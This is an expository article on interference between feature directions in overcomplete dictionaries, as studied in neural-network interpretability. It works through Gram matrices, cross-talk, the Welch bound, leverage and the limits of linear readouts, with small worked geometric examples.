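# Interference in overcomplete feature dictionaries

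## What does it mean for two features to interfere?

Interference occurs when a neural network represents two properties of its input along directions that are not perpendicular, so measuring one property also picks up some of the other. The subject belongs mainly to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Researchers want to read individual properties from a network's internal state, but they have reason to think the state holds more properties than it has coordinates. Researchers in signal processing and the neuroscience of vision encountered the same problem earlier, and much of the mathematics comes from those fields.

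A network processes an input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a list of $m$ numbers, the activation vector $h$. A *feature* is a property of the input with a numerical value, which is zero when the property is absent. For example, "contains a dog" is a feature of an image, and "is in French" is a feature of a text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last without claiming to have settled the question. For the geometry, we need only a list of $d$ properties and their values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ on each input.

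Each feature has a *feature direction* $w_i$, a vector of $m$ numbers that the network adds to the activation after multiplying it by the feature's value. The activation is the sum of these contributions:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d = Wf.$$

The *dictionary* is the matrix $W$, which has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, one for each direction. It is *overcomplete* when $d$ exceeds $m$. By convention, every $w_i$ has length 1, so $f_i$ alone determines the strength of the feature.

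Only the step from $f$ to $h$ is linear here. The function from a photograph to the value of "contains a dog" can be as complicated as the earlier layers allow. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks store their features as such a sum, which has to be tested empirically. It fits many concepts well, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions: some quantities vary along curves, and some concepts take up several dimensions at once. Even where the hypothesis holds, a trained network's activation usually contains a remainder $\xi$ that the listed features don't explain, so $h = Wf + \xi$. Setting $\xi = 0$ at first makes the algebra easier.

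A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. Some overlap is therefore unavoidable in any overcomplete dictionary, as *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Superposition* means storing more recoverable features than there are dimensions, along such overlapping directions. The definition specifies "recoverable" because any number of directions can be drawn even in a plane. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) makes this requirement precise with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A single decoder, which estimates $f$ from $h$, must reconstruct every feature in the set with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ times that feature's variance.

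### Signal and cross-talk

The inner product of two vectors, written $w_i^\top w_j$, is the number one gets by multiplying their entries pairwise and adding up. For vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. The simplest way to read feature $i$ from an activation is to take the inner product of $h$ with the feature's own direction. This is a *tied* readout. Putting $h = Wf$ into it gives

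$$w_i^\top h = \underbrace{f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}}.$$

The signal is the value one wanted, and *cross-talk* is what the other features add to the reading. Each of those features is weighted by its *overlap* with the feature being read, which is the inner product of their directions. These overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of the *Gram matrix* $G = W^\top W$, the $d \times d$ matrix of inner products between feature directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1. The tied readings together are $W^\top h = Gf$, which equals $f on every input only if $G$ is the identity matrix, meaning that all the directions are perpendicular. When they are not, as Elhage and colleagues put it, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating".

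The smallest symmetrical example in a plane has three features in two dimensions, with their directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

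Suppose that a feature has the value 1 when it is present. Multiplying $G$ by the feature values then gives these readings:

| Features present | Feature values | Activation | Tied readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the first | (1, 0, 0) | $w_1$ | (1, −½, −½) |
| first and second | (1, 1, 0) | $w_1 + w_2 = -w_3$ | (½, ½, −1) |
| all three | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature present, its own reading is correct and the two absent features each read −½. With two present, both read half their true value, and the absent feature has the reading furthest from zero. That reading is negative, so nonlinear readouts can rule it out if feature values are known never to be negative. With all three present, the contributions cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with no features. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can therefore distinguish the full pattern from the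 empty one. More inputs collide than the table suggests, because adding the same amount to all three values never changes $h$. For example, an input with values (2, 1, 1) produces the same activation as one with values (1, 0, 0).

The Gram matrix is the same in every row of the table, but the cross-talk on feature 1 goes from 0 to −½ to −1. This is because the overlap between two directions is fixed once training ends, while cross-talk also depends on the input. An overlap of −½ has no effect on an input where both features are zero, and overlaps of opposite sign can cancel. Cross-talk can also be helpful. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on data about which words occur together in stretches of text, and found arrangements in which the word "December" moves the reading for "Christmas" in the right direction, because the two words tend to appear together.

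The amount of cross-talk in a dictionary therefore depends on which features are active together. The *support* of an input is the set of features active on it, and $k$ is the size of that set. The cross-talk on feature $i$ is a sum over the features in the support other than $i$. The *density* $p$ is the probability that a given feature is active on an input, and sparse features have low density. (Elhage and colleagues specify the probability that a feature is zero, so a sparsity of 0.8 in their paper is a density of 0.2.) Two features *co-activate* when both are active on the same input.

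If 10,000 features are each active independently with $p = 0.001$, an average of 10 are active on each input, and a given pair co-activates on one input in a million. Feature $j$ is active on one input in a thousand, and each time it adds $G_{ij} f_j$ to the reading of feature $i$. On 999 out of every 1,000 of those inputs, feature $i$ is absent and its correct reading is zero. Most interference in a sparse dictionary therefore produces faint false readings of absent features, and less often distorts the readings of features that are present. This calculation assumes independence, but real features can co-activate at rates much higher than $p^2$, as with December and Christmas, or much lower.

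### Reading along a different direction

Nothing forces a reader of the activation to measure feature $i$ along $w_i$. A neuron in the next layer has incoming weights of its own, and a researcher who trains a linear probe (a linear formula fitted to predict one property from $h$) ends up with whatever direction predicts best. Call the chosen direction $v_i$. This *untied* readout gives

$$v_i^\top h = (v_i^\top w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i^\top w_j)\, f_j,$$

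and the weights are now entries of $M = V^\top W$, where the columns of $V$ are the readout directions. The two matrices coincide if $V = W$. Otherwise $G$ describes how the features lie relative to one another, and $M$ describes what a particular reader gets from them.

Two directions at 60 degrees in a plane show how much $G$ and $M$ can differ. Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Their overlap is ½, and the tied reading of the first feature is $f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2$. If we instead read with $v_1 = (1, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3})$, which is perpendicular to $w_2$ and has inner product 1 with $w_1$, the reading becomes exactly $f_1$. The choice $v_2 = (0, \tfrac{2}{\sqrt3})$ does the same for the second feature, so $M$ is the identity while $G$ still has ½ off its diagonal. However, $v_1$ is longer than $w_1$, so if the remainder $\xi$ is random noise of equal size in every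 direction, the untied reading has a third more noise variance than the tied one.

The same trick fails for the three directions at 120 degrees. They sum to zero, so for any $v_1$ whatever,

$$v_1^\top w_2 + v_1^\top w_3 = -\,v_1^\top w_1.$$

For the reading to include feature 1 at full strength, the two cross-talk weights must add up to −1. The tied readout splits them evenly, −½ and −½. The readout $(1, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3})$ is perpendicular to this example's $w_2$, so it gives feature 2 a weight of 0 and feature 3 a weight of −1. Changing the readout can therefore shift the cross-talk between features but not remove it. More generally, an overcomplete dictionary leaves some cross-talk in every linear readout, because the rank of $M$ (its number of linearly independent columns) is at most $m$, while the $d \times d$ identity has rank $d > m$.

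Confusing $G$ with $M$ can make interference look larger or smaller than it is. Two features can overlap heavily without the next layer mixing their signals, since its weights may be perpendicular to the unwanted feature. The signals can also mix when the overlap is small, since a badly chosen $v_i$ can pick up even a feature that is perpendicular to $w_i$.

Definitions of superposition differ on whether the 60-degree pair qualifies. Under a quick test from Elhage and colleagues, a linear representation is in superposition if $W^\top W$ is not invertible. The pair's Gram matrix is invertible, so the pair is not in superposition by this test. It is in superposition under the definition of Prieto and colleagues, because the two directions overlap and both features are recoverable. The usage above requires more features than dimensions, which excludes the pair. The two features still interfere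 under a tied readout, even though the layer has enough dimensions for both.

### Why a mixed neuron is not evidence of interference

Much of the early interest in superposition came from *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. A neuron here is one coordinate of $h$. Having polysemantic neurons is different from having interference, because a rotation of the space can change which neurons are polysemantic without changing how much the features interfere.

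If two features have directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives $(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2})$ and $(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2})$. The first neuron now has the value $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt2$ and the second $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$, so both neurons respond to both features. The inner product of the two directions is still zero, and the tied readings still return $f_1$ and $f_2$ exactly. More generally, a rotation $R$ can change every neuron's response, but it preserves the Gram matrix of any dictionary $W$, and therefore the tied readings, because $(RW)^\top (RW) = W^\top R^\top R W = W^\top W$. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system.

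Superposition does make some mixing of neurons inevitable. If a layer stores $d$ features with non-zero directions in fewer than $d$ neurons, every feature must touch at least one neuron, so at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. But mixing alone is weak evidence of superposition, because it can also occur when a layer has enough dimensions for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and others in which this happened because random starting weights left several features on one neuron. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes have no special status where no operation acts on the coordinates one at a time, as with word vectors, and they avoid calling those axes neurons. The question of mixed neurons does not arise there, but overlap between features is still well defined.

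### Where the question came from

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), a vision science paper, described a patch of a photograph as a "linear superposition of (not necessarily orthogonal) basis functions". That is $h = Wf$ with an image in place of the activation. Olshausen and Field also guessed that any one natural image needs only a few functions out of a large set. An algorithm that looked for such *sparse* descriptions of natural scenes learned small oriented edge detectors, much like the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Their procedure for finding an image's coefficients uses the Gram matrix. It starts from the tied readings and subtracts what the current coefficients already account for, weighted by the inner products of the basis functions. Their dictionary had 192 functions for patches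 of 256 pixels, so by a plain count it was not overcomplete, although the method allowed it to be. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) addressed the overcomplete case directly.

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, asked which combination of vectors from a known dictionary produces a given signal with the fewest non-zero coefficients. Earlier work had covered only dictionaries made by joining two orthogonal bases. Finding the answer generally takes a search over combinations. Their method replaces that search with an easier problem, minimizing the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

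A similar overlap occurs in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, with each sense weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous ones. For one embedding method, GloVe, the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.91 with a thousand merged pairs and 0.77 with thirty thousand. A single vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so to find the senses they required all words to share a set of about 2,000 directions and allowed each word only a few of them. Unlike interference in an activation, this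 overlap doesn't depend on the input. The vector for "tie" is the same in every sentence, so its clothing sense always has the same weight and is never switched on or off.

Elhage and colleagues brought the question to interpretability in earnest in 2022. Others had already speculated about superposition, but *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it under controlled conditions. Small networks were trained to compress artificial features of known density into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were sparse enough, the networks kept more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues could compute every overlap between features because they knew the dictionary $W$. The dictionary of a trained language model is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it, most often with sparse autoencoders. Vafaii and colleagues, including Olshausen, trace the roots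 of this method to the 1996 work on images.

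## How small can the overlaps be made?

The average overlap in an overcomplete dictionary has a lower limit that depends only on the number of features, $d$, and the number of dimensions, $m$. The limit holds for any data and training procedure, so it applies to a language model with an unknown dictionary as well as to a toy network.

The proof works for any $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions. It uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $G$, the factors by which $G$ scales the vectors it doesn't turn.

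1. Every diagonal entry of $G$ is 1, so the diagonal adds up to $d$. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its trace, which also equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of $G$ therefore add up to $d$.
2. The matrix $W$ has $m$ rows, so $G = W^\top W$ has rank at most $m$, and at most $m$ of its eigenvalues differ from zero. Call these $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$.
3. Because $G$ is symmetric, the squares of all its entries add up to $\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_m^2$.
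4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m)^2 \le m\,(\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_m^2)$. The left side is $d^2$, so the squared entries of $G$ add up to at least $d^2/m$.

The diagonal entries contribute $d$ to that total. Subtracting them leaves the overlaps, with each pair counted twice:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i^\top w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d \;=\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

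There are $d(d-1)$ off-diagonal entries, and the largest squared overlap is at least as big as the average one. The *coherence* $\mu$ of a dictionary, its largest absolute overlap, therefore satisfies

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in a paper on correlations between signals. It is 0 when $d = m$ and $1/m$ when $d = m+1$. As $d$ grows, it approaches $1/\sqrt m$ from below, so adding features beyond a few multiples of $m$ barely changes the bound.

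A regular pentagon, with five directions spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, is a good check on the formula. Each direction has an overlap of $\cos 72° = 0.309$ with two of the others and $\cos 144° = -0.809$ with the other two. The squares of these overlaps add up to $2(0.0955) + 2(0.6545) = 1.5$ per direction, or 7.5 for all five. The formula also gives $5 \times 3/2 = 7.5$, so the pentagon has the smallest possible total.

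The pentagon's largest overlap is 0.809, which is above the Welch bound of 0.612 for five directions in a plane. No other arrangement does better. Only the absolute size of an overlap counts here, so we can treat each direction as a line through the origin. Five lines divide 180 degrees into five angles, at least one of which is 36 degrees or less, so some pair must overlap by at least $\cos 36° \approx 0.809$.

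### When the bounds hold with equality

Step 4 is the only inequality in the proof of the total. It becomes an equality when all $m$ eigenvalues are the same, and since they add up to $d$, each must be $d/m$. The $m \times m$ matrix $WW^\top$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $W^\top W$, so the condition is

$$WW^\top = \frac{d}{m}\, I.$$

A dictionary of unit directions with this property is called a *unit-norm tight frame*. For any unit vector $x$, the squared inner products $(w_i^\top x)^2$ add up to $d/m$, so the dictionary covers the space evenly. For the pentagon, the sum is 2.5.

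A tight frame meets the Welch bound only if its overlaps are all equal in absolute size. The three directions at 120 degrees meet it, since their overlaps all have absolute size ½, which is the bound for $d = 3$ and $m = 2$. Such *equiangular* tight frames are rare. *Game of Sloanes* (2019), a study of the best known arrangements, gives a necessary condition due to Gerzon: a frame of real vectors can have at most $m(m+1)/2$ directions. The limit in a plane is three, so the pentagon's five directions cannot meet the Welch bound. For $m = 768$ the limit is 295,296, but a frame does not necessarily exist for every number of directions below that. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) notes that for complex vectors some permitted sizes have no equiangular tight frame, and that mathematicians do not know in general which sizes do.

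The total-overlap bound is the first in a family of bounds. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives the whole family from the Gram matrix and its counterpart $WW^\top$. The other bounds limit how small sums of higher powers of the overlaps can be, and these sums give more weight to a few large overlaps.

### What random directions achieve

Suppose we draw each direction independently and uniformly from the unit vectors in $m$ dimensions. To find the typical overlap of $w_i$ and $w_j$, we can rotate the space until $w_j$ lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of $w_i$. The squared coordinates of $w_i$ add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages $1/m$. The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is therefore $1/\sqrt m$.

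For a random dictionary of $d$ features in $m$ dimensions, the expected total of the squared overlaps is $d(d-1)/m$, which is $(d-1)/(d-m)$ times the minimum. With twice as many features as dimensions, this is about double the minimum. For $m = 768$ and $d = 16{,}384$, it is only 5% above the minimum.

The largest overlap is several times the typical one, because so many pairs have a chance to be close. The overlap of two random directions behaves roughly like normally distributed noise with standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$, so its absolute size exceeds $t$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-mt^2/2}$. There are about $d^2/2$ pairs. The expected number of pairs beyond $t$ falls to around one when $mt^2/2 = 2 \ln d$, which gives

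$$\mu \approx \sqrt{\frac{4 \ln d}{m}}.$$

Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, proved that this is the correct limit as long as $\ln d$ grows more slowly than $m$. With $m$ fixed at 768, the formulas give:

| Features $d$ | Welch bound | Typical random overlap | Largest random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.20 |
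| 16,384 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.22 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.27 |

At 16,384 features, most of the 134 million pairs are within a few degrees of perpendicular, and the closest pair is about 77 degrees apart. A more exact limit law in the same paper includes a correction for finite size, which lowers the median of the largest overlap to about 0.21. A designed dictionary could make the largest overlap several times smaller, but it could hardly reduce the typical overlap.

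The last column grows very slowly with $d$, so a modest tolerance leaves room for a great many directions. Cai and Jiang also covered the case in which $\ln d$ grows in proportion to $m$. If $\ln d = \beta m$, the largest overlap tends to $\sqrt{1 - e^{-4\beta}}$. Turned around, this means that a random dictionary stays within a tolerance $\mu$ up to roughly

$$d \approx (1 - \mu^2)^{-m/4}$$

directions, a number exponential in $m$. For $m = 768$ and a tolerance of 0.3 it comes to about 70 million, and doubling $m$ squares it. The geometric reason is that the share of all directions lying close to a given one shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises, so each new direction rules out very little of what remains.

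These counts are based on overlaps between pairs of features, but an activation is a sum over all the active features. If feature values lie between −1 and 1, then $k$ active features can add as much as $k\mu$ to the tied reading of an absent one. At $\mu = 0.22$, five features can in the worst case produce a false reading larger than 1, the value of a feature at full strength. Small overlaps do not prevent exact collisions either. Any $m+1$ of the directions are linearly dependent, so some list of values for those features, not all zero, produces the same activation as an empty input. A guarantee about sums therefore has to restrict which features can be active together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) found that for a single linear readout, the required width grows almost as fast as $k^2$.

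### The best readout for one feature

An untied readout could separate two features at 60 degrees, and Garg and colleagues showed that even the many directions of an overcomplete dictionary can overlap heavily while the cross-talk weights in $M = V^\top W$ stay small. Two spare dimensions are enough. We start with a nearly perpendicular dictionary and tied readouts, then set the first spare coordinate to 3 in every feature direction and the second to 3 in every readout direction, leaving the others at 0. The new coordinates add nothing to any product $v_i^\top w_j$, so $M$ stays the same. But any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout directions. The readouts also become more sensitive to noise. After we rescale the feature directions to length 1 and the readouts to match, each readout is ten times as long as before and picks up a hundred times the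 noise variance. Garg and colleagues prove a related general result, that limiting the length of the vectors restricts how unusual the geometry can be.

How little cross-talk can a linear readout have, then, if we may choose it freely for a given dictionary? Let $S = WW^\top$, and assume that the directions span the space, so that $S$ is invertible. We want a readout $v$ that returns feature $i$ at full strength, $v^\top w_i = 1$, with the smallest possible sum of squared weights on the other features. Over all features, including $i$, the squared weights add up to $v^\top S v$, so the quantity to minimise is $v^\top S v - 1$. Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to the vectors $S^{1/2}v$ and $S^{-1/2}w_i$, gives

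$$1 = (v^\top w_i)^2 \;\le\; (v^\top S v)\,(w_i^\top S^{-1} w_i).$$

The last factor is the *leverage* of feature $i$,

$$h_i = w_i^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} w_i,$$

a single number for each feature that has nothing to do with the entries of the activation $h$. The inequality says that $v^\top S v \ge 1/h_i$, so

$$\min_{v^\top w_i = 1} \; \sum_{j \ne i} (v^\top w_j)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{h_i} - 1,$$

and the readout that reaches the minimum is $v_i = S^{-1}w_i / h_i$. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use this result to study trained dictionaries. They claim no novelty for the optimisation, which they trace to a 1969 method of Jack Capon's for sensor arrays.

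Leverage is at most 1, because a sum of squares cannot be negative. It equals 1 when some readout isolates the feature completely, as it does for both features in the 60-degree pair. In the 120-degree arrangement, $S = \tfrac32 I$, so every leverage is ⅔ and the least cross-talk is ½. The tied readout, with weights −½ and −½, reaches that minimum, while the readout with weights 0 and −1 has twice as much cross-talk.

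Leverage is also in fixed supply. Adding it up over the features gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^d h_i = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(W^\top S^{-1} W\right) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(S^{-1} W W^\top\right) = \operatorname{tr}(I_m) = m.$$

The average leverage is therefore $m/d$ in every dictionary, so one feature can become easier to isolate only if others become harder to isolate. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the average is 0.047. A feature with exactly that leverage has a least cross-talk of $1/0.047 - 1 \approx 20.3$. Spread over the other 16,383 features, this gives a typical weight of 0.035, which equals the Welch bound.

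The agreement is no accident. Write $c = m/d$ for the average leverage. If we expand the square on the right and use the fact that the leverages add up to $m$, we get

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \left(\frac{1}{h_i} - 1\right) \;=\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^d \frac{(h_i - c)^2}{c^2\, h_i}.$$

The left side is the total cross-talk under the best linear readout of every feature, and the first term on the right is the floor from the pentagon calculation. Optimizing the readouts therefore does not lower the floor. The last term is the amount by which a dictionary's total cross-talk under these readouts exceeds the floor, and it measures how unevenly the leverage is distributed. It is zero only when every feature has leverage $m/d$.

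For example, let three directions in a plane be $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = w_3 = (0,1)$. Their leverages are 1, ½ and ½, so the least cross-talk is 0 for the first feature and 1 for each of the others. The total is 2, which is ½ above the floor of 1.5. The unevenness term accounts for this difference, with ¼ from the first feature and ⅛ from each of the others.

Because $h_i$ appears in the denominator, features with little leverage contribute the most to the excess. A feature with half the average leverage adds three times as much as one with one and a half times the average.

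### A dictionary on the floor that cannot be read

Random dictionaries distribute leverage very evenly, simply because no feature is different from any other. Borobia and colleagues computed the ratio of the least total cross-talk to the floor for seven random dictionaries, with between 4.5 and 85 times as many features as dimensions, and found values from 1.0000 to 1.0005. Small dictionaries do slightly worse: with 100 features in 50 dimensions, untrained ones had an average ratio of 1.0187. Researchers had taken nearness to the floor as a sign that training finds an efficient geometry. Since a dictionary that has learned nothing also comes this close, the ratio is informative only next to that of a random dictionary of the same shape. (Published sparse autoencoder dictionaries turn out to be less even than random ones.)

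Borobia and colleagues also describe a dictionary that reaches the floor exactly but is useless. It repeats the $m$ coordinate axes $q$ times, so $W = [\,I \;\; I \;\cdots\; I\,]$ and $d = qm$. Then $WW^\top = qI$, so $W$ is a tight frame, and every feature has leverage $1/q = m/d$. But features $i$ and $i+m$ have the same direction, so when one of them is active, no decoder can determine which.

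In a plane, two copies of the axes give four directions. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with its duplicate and 0 with the other two, for a total squared overlap of 4. Four lines at 45-degree intervals also have a total of 4, but their largest overlap is only 0.707 and no two features coincide. The total measures how much overlap a dictionary has, but does not show whether it is concentrated in a few harmful pairs or spread across many harmless ones. The coherence does detect duplicates, since it equals 1 whenever a direction is repeated. A total close to the floor is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is well arranged.

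### Why readings need unit gain

All of these limits assume that the readout returns feature $i$ at full strength, so that the diagonal entries of $M$ are 1. Without that condition, we could make the cross-talk as small as we like by multiplying each readout by a small number. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with the 120-degree directions, scaling the three tied readouts by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest off-diagonal entry of $M$ then has size 1/20, a tenth of the supposed minimum of ½, but the signals have also shrunk to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. If we rescale each readout to return its own feature with weight 1, the largest cross-talk weight is ½ again. The bound therefore applies to the ratio of cross-talk to signal, $|M_{ij}|/|M_{ii}|$.

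The distinction matters in practice because fitting a readout by least squares does not keep the gain at 1. Shi and colleagues compare the tied readout with the linear readout of least mean squared error, for uncorrelated features of equal variance and no noise. For a tight frame, the tied readout has $d/m$ times the error of the optimal one, which is a factor of 21 with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. This is not a strong case for untied readouts, because $S^{-1} = \tfrac{m}{d} I$ and the optimal readout is therefore the tied one multiplied by 0.047, with the same direction and the same ratio of cross-talk to signal. Nearly all of the improvement comes from shrinking the estimates toward zero, and the remaining error is 95% of the error from always predicting the feature's mean.

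### Do the overlaps depend on the coordinates?

Every overlap so far is an ordinary inner product of coordinates. Cain (2026) objects, in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, that a network does not fix those coordinates. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a weight matrix $A$. If we replace $h$ by $Dh$, where $D$ is any invertible $m \times m$ matrix, and replace $A$ by $AD^{-1}$, the network computes the same function, because $AD^{-1}Dh = Ah$. But the feature directions are now the columns of $DW$, and their Gram matrix becomes $W^\top D^\top D W$ instead of $W^\top W$.

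Cain measured the size of the effect on activations, whose cosines depend on the coordinates in the same way. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a transformation of this kind left every prediction unchanged but changed the cosine between two activations by 0.13 on average. In an image classifier, the average change was 0.05. These averages depend on the choice of $D$, so they show that cosines can change, but not how far off they are in any given network.

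The 120-degree arrangement shows what can happen to feature directions. If we double the second coordinate, the cosine between $w_2$ and $w_3$ goes from −0.5 to −0.85, while the cosine between $w_1$ and either of them shrinks to −0.28. The leverages, however, are still ⅔ each. For any invertible $D$,

$$(Dw_i)^\top \left(D W W^\top D^\top\right)^{-1} (Dw_i) = w_i^\top D^\top D^{-\top} (WW^\top)^{-1} D^{-1} D\, w_i = h_i.$$

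The least cross-talk $1/h_i - 1$ is therefore the same in all coordinate systems, as expected, since an unrestricted linear readout can undo $D$. The matrix $M$ for a given reader also stays the same, provided that its readout directions change along with the activation, as the weights $A$ do. The tied readout is not preserved, because measuring along $Dw_i$ after the change is a different operation from measuring along $w_i$ before it.

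*Whitening* is the change of coordinates $D$ that gives the activations the same variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and no remainder $\xi$, $D$ is proportional to $S^{-1/2}$. If we drop the constant, the whitened direction of feature $i$ is $S^{-1/2}w_i$, and its squared length is the feature's leverage, $w_i^\top S^{-1} w_i = h_i$. The best linear readout is the tied readout in whitened coordinates, scaled up to unit gain. With tied readouts, the random dictionary with 16,384 features has 5% more cross-talk than the minimum because its $WW^\top$ is not quite a multiple of the identity. Whitening makes it one, so the cross-talk under the best linear readouts is almost at the minimum.

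The objection is weaker in some layers than in others, because it requires everything downstream to begin with a linear map that can absorb $D^{-1}$. Dividing the activation by its length, for example, gives a different result after most choices of $D$. Rotations are an exception, but they also leave $G$ unchanged. The choice of coordinates also matters when there is noise. If the remainder $\xi$ is equally large in every direction before the change, it generally is not afterwards, and it causes more error in a long readout than in a short one. As Borobia and colleagues acknowledge, a quantity that does not depend on the choice of coordinates gives no information about robustness to noise.

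Leverage depends on the units in which we measure the features. If we halve $w_i$ and double $f_i$, every activation stays the same, but the leverage of feature $i$ falls and that of others rises, keeping the total at $m$. By convention every direction has length 1, which fixes the units, but length depends on the coordinates. In the stretched 120-degree example, rescaling the three directions back to length 1 changes their leverages from ⅔ each to 0.87, 0.57 and 0.57. Borobia and colleagues rescale the columns of every dictionary to length 1 before they compute anything, because otherwise shrinking a few columns of a random dictionary would raise its cross-talk ratio above that of any trained dictionary they examined.

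## Why does sparsity help a nonlinear readout more than a linear one?

Cross-talk occurs less often when features are rarer, but the floor on its size stays the same because it depends only on $m$ and $d$. A readout benefits from rarer cross-talk only if it treats small or negative readings differently from large ones. A linear readout cannot do that, because it multiplies every reading by the same factor.

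### The error of a linear readout

Suppose that a readout $V$ estimates all the feature values at once, and that we add a constant to each reading so that it is right on average. With no remainder $\xi$, the errors on an input are the entries of $(M - I)(f - \bar f)$, where $\bar f$ lists the average feature values. Squaring these errors, adding them up and averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f - f\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left((M-I)\,\Sigma\,(M-I)^\top\right).$$

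Here $\hat f$ is the list of estimates, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Shi and colleagues also include a remainder that is independent of the features and has covariance $\Sigma_\xi$, which adds the term $\operatorname{tr}(V^\top \Sigma_\xi V)$.

This formula depends on the data only through $\Sigma$. Borobia and colleagues conclude that every linear readout has the same error on two feature distributions with the same second moments. For example, suppose one set of independent features takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability on every input, and a second set takes the values 10 and −10 with equal probability on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so a linear readout makes the same average error on both, although only the second set is sparse.

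If the features are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$, then $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$ and the error is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M - I$. Since $W$ maps $d$ dimensions to only $m$, there are at least $d - m$ orthonormal vectors $n$ with $Wn = 0$, so adding any of them to $f$ leaves the activation unchanged. Because $M = V^\top W$, each of these vectors satisfies $(M - I)n = -n$ and contributes 1 to the sum of squares, whatever $V$ is. The error is therefore at least $\sigma^2(d-m)$ out of a total variance of $\sigma^2 d$, so a linear readout can explain at most a fraction $m/d$ of the variance.

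If the feature directions span the space, the readout with $M = W^\top S^{-1} W$ reaches this limit, where $S = WW^\top$ as before. The diagonal entries of this $M$ are the leverages. Write $R_i^2$ for the share of feature $i$'s variance that a readout explains, which is 1 minus its expected squared error divided by its variance. Since $M$ is now a symmetric projection, row $i$ of $I - M$ has squared length $1 - h_i$, and so

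$$R_i^2 = h_i.$$

The leverages add up to $m$, so the average $R^2$ of the best linear readouts is exactly $m/d$ in every such dictionary.

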